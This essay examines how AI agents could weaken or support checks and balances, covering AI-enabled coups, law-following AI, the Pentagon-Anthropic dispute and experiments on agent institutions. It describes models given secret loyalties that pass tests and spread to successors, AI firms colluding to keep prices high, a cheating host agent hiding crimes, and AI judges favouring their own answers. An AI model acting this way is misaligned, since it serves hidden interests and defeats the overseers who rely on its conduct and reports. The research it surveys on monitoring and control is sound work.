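In September 1972 President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave the tax commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred people who had worked for or donated to Nixon's election opponent, and asked him to investigate them. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in a safe. Congress and the courts could not have intervened, because they didn't know about the list. American law now forbids a president to ask for an audit of a particular person and requires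 any tax employee who receives such a request to report it, a safeguard that depends on a human employee receiving the request.

Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 100 officials, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that all 100 quietly comply is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI agents do most of the work and only five officials need to know, the chance rises to about 90%. The agents might refuse too, but copies of one model will tend to make the same choice, so 95 copies are not 95 independent chances of refusal.

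Real officials aren't independent either, because they watch what their colleagues do and a leader can pick the five most loyal. Few of the American soldiers on the ground at My Lai in 1968 refused to take part in the massacre of hundreds of Vietnamese civilians, though a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and some of the villagers. The public learned of the massacre more than a year later, after Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about it from others, wrote to members of Congress.

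Officials can also obstruct orders that are lawful and right, as many in the American South did when courts ordered schools to desegregate. Voters can't dismiss a civil servant who quietly ignores the policy they voted for. An AI workforce that carried out lawful policies faithfully would be an improvement in such cases.

### Every branch still in place

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to strengthen the American executive more than Congress or the courts unless policy prevents it. The executive has more tasks to give to AI, and one person leads it, whereas members of Congress have to agree with each other before Congress can act. O'Keefe and Winter work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. All three authors accept that AI should have some role in government, and some want a large one.

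Their concerns are easiest to see if we imagine AI agents choosing which tax returns to audit. An agent given Nixon's enemies list would have no conscience and no fear of prosecution under the next president. Its designers would have built it to keep government secrets, so it would not call a journalist. It could open thousands of audits before a judge heard from a single victim. Congress could still pass laws and the courts could still rule on cases, but they might not learn of the audits until after the election.

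O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that a model could act as a "cognitive proxy" for the president, applying the president's preferences to decisions at every level of government. Those preferences now pass through several layers of officials, who soften, misread or resist them. Without those layers, the government would carry out more of the president's promises to voters, as well as more policies the president never mentioned to them.

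Some writers say there is "every reason to assume" that government AI will be obedient unless the law requires otherwise. That may prove wrong, because AI companies already train their models to refuse some requests. AI agents can also leave a fuller record than two officials talking in a corridor, but the record helps only if somebody outside the executive can read it.

### Coups that need fewer people

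*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends this reasoning to the seizure of power. Someone who wants to overthrow a constitution has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and in South Korea in 2024 many soldiers were reluctant. The paper describes three ways in which AI could reduce the need for their cooperation.

A head of government could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to the leader instead of to the law. Someone who helps build a model could give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves that person when it matters. If the model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A small group might also have sole access to models much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

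The full argument requires AI that can do nearly everything a coup's supporters do, including controlling the streets. AI agents can already do a good deal of office work, but armies still consist mostly of people. Partial automation could still matter, because in the example above most of the protection disappears when the number of people needed falls from 100 to five. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument is based on incentives, as Cornwallis's argument against courts run by tax collectors was.

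### Who decides what is illegal?

One response, proposed by O'Keefe and three co-authors in *Law-Following AI* (2025), is to design AI agents to refuse to break the law for the people they serve, above all in government. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that the law places duties on persons, and an AI agent isn't one, so telling it to follow the law is "a bit like saying 'cows should follow the law'". The proposed solution is to give agents legal duties but not rights.

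A harder question is who decides what the law requires. Leaving that to the model gives the company that trained it great influence over the answer. If the executive's own lawyers decide, a president may get the opinion he wants. In 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind most of the executive in practice, approved waterboarding and other brutal interrogation methods, though it later withdrew that advice.

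Courts are more independent, but slow. They took about a year to reach a final ruling that Trump's emergency tariffs were unlawful, and three of the nine Supreme Court justices dissented. An AI customs agent that refused to collect those tariffs from the first day would have been right about the law, but few people would want software to predict how a divided court will rule and act on that prediction.

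Military law offers a more modest standard. American soldiers must generally obey orders, but not patently illegal ones, such as an order to commit a crime. An AI agent could likewise refuse orders that are obviously illegal. In doubtful cases, it could go ahead with anything a court could later undo, keep a record, and wait for a ruling before doing anything irreversible. Without such a pause, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions an hour would make 720,000 in the three days it might take to get an emergency court order.

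A law-following agent also gives no protection against bad laws. In Germany after the Enabling Act, it would have carried out the cabinet's decrees. Some human officials refuse legal but cruel orders, but an agent built only to follow the law would carry them out. In 2026 the American government and an AI company fought over whether a model should refuse anything the law allows.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

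Anthropic let the American military use its AI model Claude, but the contract prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the defence department (now called the Department of War), told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude was a "supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

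The government argued that a private company should not be able to limit military operations. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which made officials doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic said it had no "kill switch", but the judges who sided with the government replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever.

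Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, and said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported every other lawful use of AI for national security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also worried that a swarm of autonomous drones would replace soldiers who might refuse an illegal order.

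The courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the main designation by 2 to 1. The majority found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions, and that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

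Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and becoming a "national security threat". In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

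The government had good reason not to rely on a supplier whose terms it couldn't accept, but it could have bought from someone else without calling Anthropic a security risk. The designation also covers contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems, and it gives other AI companies a reason to agree to the department's terms.

A company's refusal is also a weak substitute for an official's. Anthropic answers to its owners, can change its policy, and has competitors. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If Congress wrote the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, neither the supplier nor the department would set them.

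### Withdrawing a model

The government can also decide who can use a model at all. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme to test powerful AI models before release. The order said that it did not authorise any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the company restored them on 1 July.

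OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government was starting to choose which companies and agencies could use new models. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases.

The government had a serious reason to act, because Mythos was unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems and a government can't undo an attack. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action arbitrary and suggests that the feud over military use had something to do with it, but acknowledges that Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is also very critical of the action but concedes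 that it may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The executive performed all four functions: it set the standard, decided whether each model met it, enforced the decision and distributed access. The government finished the scheme's rules in August but did not publish them, so a company can't easily show that officials have misapplied them. The think tank imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the secrecy would make it hard to detect.

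Control over a widely used model is like the power to appoint and dismiss officials, but on a larger scale. A president who replaces an agency's head still has to work with its staff, whereas someone who can retrain the model that does the staff's work can change how all of it is done at once. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, with its own place in the checks and balances alongside people, states and businesses. In both of these disputes, though, people were fighting over who would control the models, so calling the model an actor could distract attention from whoever trains it.

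### Albania's minister and the Emirates' laws

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement and make government contracts free of corruption. Diella was then a virtual assistant that helped people get documents from a government website, and Rama said it would take over contract decisions gradually. The decree that created his government made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running Diella, so the appointment did not add a minister who could disagree with him.

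The people who write the tender requirements or maintain a procurement program can still take bribes. Albania's state computing agency developed one such program, Diella. In December 2025 a court placed the agency's director under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected rigging of the agency's own tenders. The suspicions did not concern Diella's decisions, but they show why a procurement program needs an inspector who doesn't work for the body that runs it.

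The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write its laws. A new office would link existing laws with court rulings and data on public services, and the AI would suggest amendments. The government forecast that this could make law-making up to 70% faster. The plan left the rulers and their ministers to decide which suggestions to accept.

The legislature in the Emirates was also a weak check to begin with. The Federal National Council has 40 members, only half of them elected, and it can advise on laws but not block them. Faster drafting could do more damage in a country with a powerful parliament. If ministers can produce a 400-page bill overnight, members may have to vote before they have understood it, unless they have similar AI tools.

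### AI that works for the other branches

AI could help the bodies that check the executive, which have far fewer staff than the departments they oversee. For years, Brazil's federal audit court has used a program called Alice to scan new government tenders and alert auditors to suspicious ones. Alice deals with the same kind of corruption as Diella, but it is used by auditors, who don't award the contracts. Auditors can still find fraud that Alice misses, and nobody automatically loses a contract because of a false alarm.

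O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government agents could send reports to congressional committees, answer subpoenas and obey court orders automatically. They also ask whether an AI auditor could inspect secret systems without revealing the secrets. Courts often defer to agencies because the agencies know more, but that reason would weaken if judges had equally good technical help.

Better AI tools can't supply evidence that the executive withholds, and they can't make members of Congress investigate a president of their own party. If Congress and the executive use the same model, they may make the same mistakes. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) argues that people should lead the auditing of AI agents, and warns against adding layers of software that exclude them. But people can't read millions of decisions. A reasonable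 division of labor is for software to search the records, and for auditors to choose what it looks for and check a random sample themselves.

The main proposals protect against different things:

| Safeguard | What it could prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that refuse clearly illegal orders | Officials using AI to commit crimes | Someone retrains the agent or changes the law |
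| Human approval for arrests, force and other grave acts | Secret use of the state's most dangerous powers | The leader appoints loyal people, or they approve everything |
| Records that go directly to Congress and the courts | Abuse that nobody reports | Officials use another system, or Congress ignores the records |
| Several suppliers, and access for more than one branch | Control by one company or one leader | All the suppliers give in to the same pressure |
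| Published rules and court review for restricting models | Favouritism in who gets access | Officials make informal requests instead |

Davidson and colleagues favour sharing access to powerful models and auditing the models for secret loyalties. Sharing access makes misuse by a small group harder but gives more people dangerous abilities, so it is better to share access with Congress's auditors than with the general public.

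The Center for American Progress suggests letting a president restrict an AI model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. The override would be a weak check if the president could veto it. It would be a stronger check if restrictions expired after a few weeks unless Congress renewed them, like the time limit on Trump's temporary tariffs. Even an expiry rule would not cover OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, which followed a government request, not an order. Congress could require the government to publish such requests, after a delay if they involve secrets.

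Keeping people in the most dangerous jobs comes closest to preserving the check that Walters supplied. This is easy when there are few decisions, but an official who has to approve 500 in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. A law that reserves decisions for people therefore needs to limit how many each person handles, and it also needs to protect anyone who says no.

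## Can AI agents be divided into branches that check one another?

Having AI agents check one another is one way to spare people from approving thousands of decisions. This is hardest when the agents belong to different owners, such as a buyer and several suppliers, because nobody can give orders to all of them. Several research groups have designed or built small institutions for AI agents. Most of their experiments test whether enforcement helps at all, and one compares a single enforcer with several.

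### A task's path through AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, April 2026) presents the fullest design for a separation of powers in a system of AI agents. Agents make the rules, fixed software carries them out, and people settle disputes. A treasury collects fees and fines and pays rewards. The rules are smart contracts on a public blockchain, so anyone can read them. People write the founding rules, which the agents can't change.

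Suppose that the agents share a fund and need a long technical manual translated. One of them proposes splitting the job into chapters, with a budget of $100 for the first chapter. If five agents sponsor the proposal, it goes through these steps:

1. An official agent publishes data on how well agents have performed in the past. The agents take a straw poll and then debate for up to three rounds.
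2. They vote by ranking all the options. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60% of them must take part.
3. A program checks that the winning proposal fits the budget, needs only skills that the agents have, and keeps the branches separate.
4. Another official agent turns the proposal into a contract by filling in a template, and a program checks that every figure matches.
5. Agents bid for the work.
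6. The winner translates the chapter and submits a digital fingerprint of its records, so that it can't secretly change them later. Software checks the work and freezes the task if the agent has behaved unusually.
7. If there is a problem, a panel of at least five people examines the records. It can freeze agents and fine their owners.

Bids depend 60% on quality and 40% on price. For an agent whose skills fit the task perfectly, quality is simply its reputation, so its score for a bid of p dollars is

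0.6 × reputation + 0.4 × (1 − p/100).

An agent with a reputation of 0.9 that bids $80 scores 0.62. New agents start with a reputation of 0.5, so a newcomer would have to bid less than $20 to win. A separate rule limits each agent's share of the work. If the first agent wins, it receives $80 minus fees, plus a premium of about 20% from the treasury for its good reputation. On the default settings, the treasury takes in about $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700, so people would have to adjust the rates to keep it solvent.

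The branches overlap more than they appear to. The panel that hears disputes can also amend the constitution, so the same people set the most important rules and judge the most serious cases. Fines go into the treasury that funds rewards for taking part in governance. If panel members receive any of these rewards, they will have a stake in finding people guilty, as the mayor did in *Tumey v. Ohio*.

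AgentCity also relies on four official agents, called clerks, which register the other agents, run the debates, publish the evidence and write the contracts. Ruan and Zhang assume that the clerks are honest, and leave it to later work to examine what a corrupt one could do. Clerks can't vote, but one that chose misleading evidence could still do a lot of harm, just as the Post Office's misleading evidence led juries it didn't control to convict sub-postmasters.

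Ruan and Zhang admit that the design has no defence if both the human panel and most of the agents are corrupt. The agents would pass harmful rules, the software would enforce them, and the panel would not step in. The fixed software can't be relied on to block these rules, because it checks proposals against a constitution that the panel can amend.

Nobody has yet shown that AgentCity works. The April paper lists 23 main hypotheses and describes a plan for 40 runs with 200 agents each, but its results section contains only a note that the experiments are in progress. In September, Rehm (2026) noted in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* that no completed evaluation of AgentCity had been reported.

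Even good results would be weak evidence about separation, because no version of the experiment gives all the powers to a single body for comparison. The experiment starts with agents that have no rules, then adds written instructions, then enforced contracts, and finally payments and a simulated human panel. Ruan and Zhang also have an interest in the outcome. Both work for the NetX Foundation, and Ruan's earlier working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), proposes running agent economies on NetX's blockchain with its own token.

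### When the referee cheats

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) come much closer to testing separation. They built a simulated town called CoordX World, where ten agents work, talk and vote. All ten run on a Grok model, chosen because Grok agents had been among the most violent in an earlier simulation. Agents can take 39 actions, four of which are crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. One agent, Anchor, had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict" and committed most of the crimes.

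In the first three studies, an honest program ran the town. When the program blocked crimes before they took effect, agents attempted 124 crimes across eight runs and none succeeded. Punishing crimes afterwards worked much less well. With a signed record of every action, agents could prove 92% of their reports, up from 42% when they relied on witnesses, and there were 118 crimes instead of 154. But the typical gap between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was only one hour of game time.

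The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations. One, the host, owned Anchor and three other agents. In the central version of the town, the host blocked forbidden actions, kept the only record and judged every complaint. In the shared version, each organisation kept and checked its own copy of the record. An action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it, and a complaint succeeded only if every organisation except the accused's confirmed the crime.

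Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran each version five times with an honest host and five times with a cheating one. A fixed program, not the agents, determined how the host cheated. It let the host's agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from the host's record, and made a false report against another organisation's agent every four hours of game time.

| Who enforced the rules | Was the host honest? | Crimes in five runs | False reports upheld |
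|---|---|---|---|
| The host alone | Yes | 0 | None made |
| The host alone | No | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| All three organisations | Yes | 0 | None made |
| All three organisations | No | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host upheld none of the 42 complaints against its agents. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, and more than half of its victims belonged to its own organisation. Under the shared record, the host tried to approve 79 crimes, but the other two organisations refused all of them.

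This is a testable version of Coke's objection to the College of Physicians. The central host was harmless while it was honest, but the other organisations could not tell when it stopped being honest. The shared record solved this problem because no organisation had to rule on its own agents.

The zeros in the shared version are weaker evidence than they appear, because they follow from how Hyland-Wood and colleagues wrote the software. The researchers expected this result and treated it as a check that the experiment was working. The agents had no means of attacking the software. The host also never tried some obvious ways of cheating. Every action needed the consent of both other organisations, so a hostile one could have brought the town to a halt by refusing to consent to honest actions, much as Hobbes feared. No two organisations colluded against the third, either.

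Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected the victims to stop complaining to a judge who ignored them, or to retaliate. Instead, agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. Nobody proposed removing any of the host's agents, although the rules allowed it. Madison relied on ambitious officials to resist encroachment, but in this town the only resistance came from the software.

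The study used one family of models, one very aggressive agent and runs that lasted only two game days. Two of its authors designed the CoordX protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They reduced the risk of bias by registering their plans in advance and publishing every run, but other researchers need to repeat the study with other models.

Some independent evidence suggests that fixed rules can hold when the agents change. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) built a simulated settlement in which a ledger accepted or refused every action. They damaged the agents' reasoning, replaced it with a language model, and gave agents a false belief. The false belief led to 5,455 invalid attempts, all of which the ledger refused. However, the study did not test a capable agent trying to get around the ledger.

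### Fines for firms that collude

A program can't block an action in advance if the action is harmful only in combination with others. For example, a firm is free to make less of a product, but if two firms each leave one product to the other, they can keep the prices of both products high.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues studied this in *Institutional AI* (January 2026), using a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. AI agents ran two firms that could each make two products. The study covered six pairings of three models, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Without rules against collusion, the firms colluded severely in 50% of runs. A written prohibition in the agents' instructions reduced this only to 44.4%, and made collusion worse on average when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms. With outside enforcement, severe collusion fell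 to 5.6% of runs.

The enforcer was a program that looked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could suspend it if it persisted. Firms that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced their fines.

Let p be the probability that the program catches a colluding firm, S the cost of the punishment, and Δπ the extra profit from collusion. Punishment is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit if

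pS ≥ Δπ.

If collusion earns an extra $300 and the program catches it 60% of the time, the fine must be at least $500. Fines probably worked better here than punishments did in CoordX World because these agents were told to make money, whereas Anchor was told to cause conflict.

This experiment shows that enforcement can succeed where a written rule fails, but it doesn't test separation of powers. The same researchers wrote the rules, set the thresholds and built the program that detected and punished violations. The program had nothing to gain from a dishonest decision, so there was no conflict of interest for separation to remove. To test separation, researchers could keep the same fines, let one of the two firms control the program, and compare the results with those under an outside enforcer.

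The fall in collusion may also be smaller than it looks. The enforcer monitored how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion with the same two measures. The agents could have learned to stay just below the enforcer's thresholds. Profits also fell, but partly because of the fines.

### Agents that make their own laws

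In AgentCity, agents are supposed to write the rules that govern them. Rehm tested this in a version of GovSim, a game in which agents share a fishery that collapses if they catch too much. Five agents play for up to 12 rounds, and any agent that can't cover its needs from its catch or savings drops out permanently. After fishing, the agents can propose laws written as short computer programs. A checker tests each proposal, the agents vote, and laws that win a majority run automatically in every later round.

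When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75.0% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups that could only talk. There were 40 runs of each kind, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. When there were too few fish for five agents, making laws hardly helped. Only 2.5% of groups that could make laws succeeded, and none did without laws.

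Rehm then changed the institution in the groups that were short of fish. Letting one agent pass laws without a majority raised the success rate to 15.0%, though this could be due to chance. Giving the group a starting treasury of 100 units raised it to 27.5%. The agents still had to pass a law to spend the money, and they mostly used it to support poorer members. Letting the agents reason longer also raised the rate to 27.5%, but these groups succeeded by removing members so that the rest had enough.

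Locke wanted legislators to live under their own laws so that they would be careful in making them. These agents were sometimes too careful, and voted down many laws they had drafted that would have saved most of the group by removing some members. Of 91 such proposals to remove at least two members at once, only one passed.

The voters were also easy to influence. Before each vote, they saw a short preview of what the law would do. Rehm varied when one law that removed a member took effect. Only 8% of votes were in favour when it took effect at once and the preview named the victim, compared with 55% when it took effect later and the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most knew what they were approving. Instructions had an even larger effect. When fish were scarcest, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time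 if given a sentence about duty to the community, but 2.5% of the time if given one about self-interest.

Whoever writes the previews or the agents' instructions can therefore decide many votes, even without a vote of their own. AgentCity has a clerk agent prepare its evidence briefings, so its assumption that the clerks are honest is a very large one.

### Are AI judges independent?

Fixed software can detect whether one agent has punched another, but it cannot judge whether a translation is good or a message is misleading. An institution with too many of these cases for people to decide would need AI judges, and there is growing evidence that AI judges favour their own work.

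In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four companies answer 620 questions that doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. Because this measure compares different models' rankings of the same answer, a model would not appear biased just because it wrote better answers.

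Hiding the authors' names doesn't solve the problem, since the bias appeared with the names hidden. Showing the names reduced the bias slightly. The models may recognise their own style, or they may judge answers by the same standards they use to write them.

The bias sometimes extends to related models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared the choices of AI judges with those of people and found that most judges favoured models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the effect was small and mixed: the Gemma and LLaMA judges favoured smaller models from their own families by about 4 and 3 percentage points, while the Qwen judge was about 3 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

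A panel of different models should dilute these biases. However, panels have a second problem, which is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

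In Kohli's main test the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The panel beat its best member in only one test, by a negligible margin.

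Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Some sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings. People are not fully independent either, but Kohli's equivalent figures for human judges were between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as for the models.

A panel of AI judges can still be useful when its members tend to make the same errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels in online shops, used 21 judges, each a different combination of model and instructions. Together, their votes carried about as much information as 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any single judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than writing new instructions for the same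 one.

### If every branch runs on one model

If the agents that write the rules, do the work and judge complaints were all copies of one model, the judges would often rank work by copies of themselves, with the bias that Ansari and colleagues measured. Whoever trains the model could also change all three branches at once. Ruan and Zhang recognise this danger and recommend using models from several companies.

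The correlations from the shopping study give a rough idea of how much that would help. Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions. By the earlier formula for two corrupt bodies, both would approve 5.8% of them if the checkers came from the same family, 4.1% if they came from different families, and 1% if they were truly independent. Using a different family helps, but in this example today's models would still let through about four times as many harmful actions as independent checkers would. These correlations come from ordinary mistakes about products, and they could be much higher if an attacker had found a trick that fools many models.

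Different models don't necessarily have different interests either. In the Cournot market, firms run by two different models colluded about as much as firms run by the same one. Persson and colleagues' argument for checks and balances depends on bodies that gain from stopping one another, and an institution has to create that conflict of interest through what it rewards.

Shared errors do less damage when judges can look at the original evidence. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, gave groups of agents several reports that all repeated the same mistake. Voting and debate don't remove such an error, because every report has the same source. When a small model used only reports checked against the original records, its accuracy was 68 percentage points higher than that of a model nearly nine times its size that had four attempts without such checks. This works only if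 the records are complete and somebody other than the accused keeps them. The agents in CoordX World had no such records when the host cheated.
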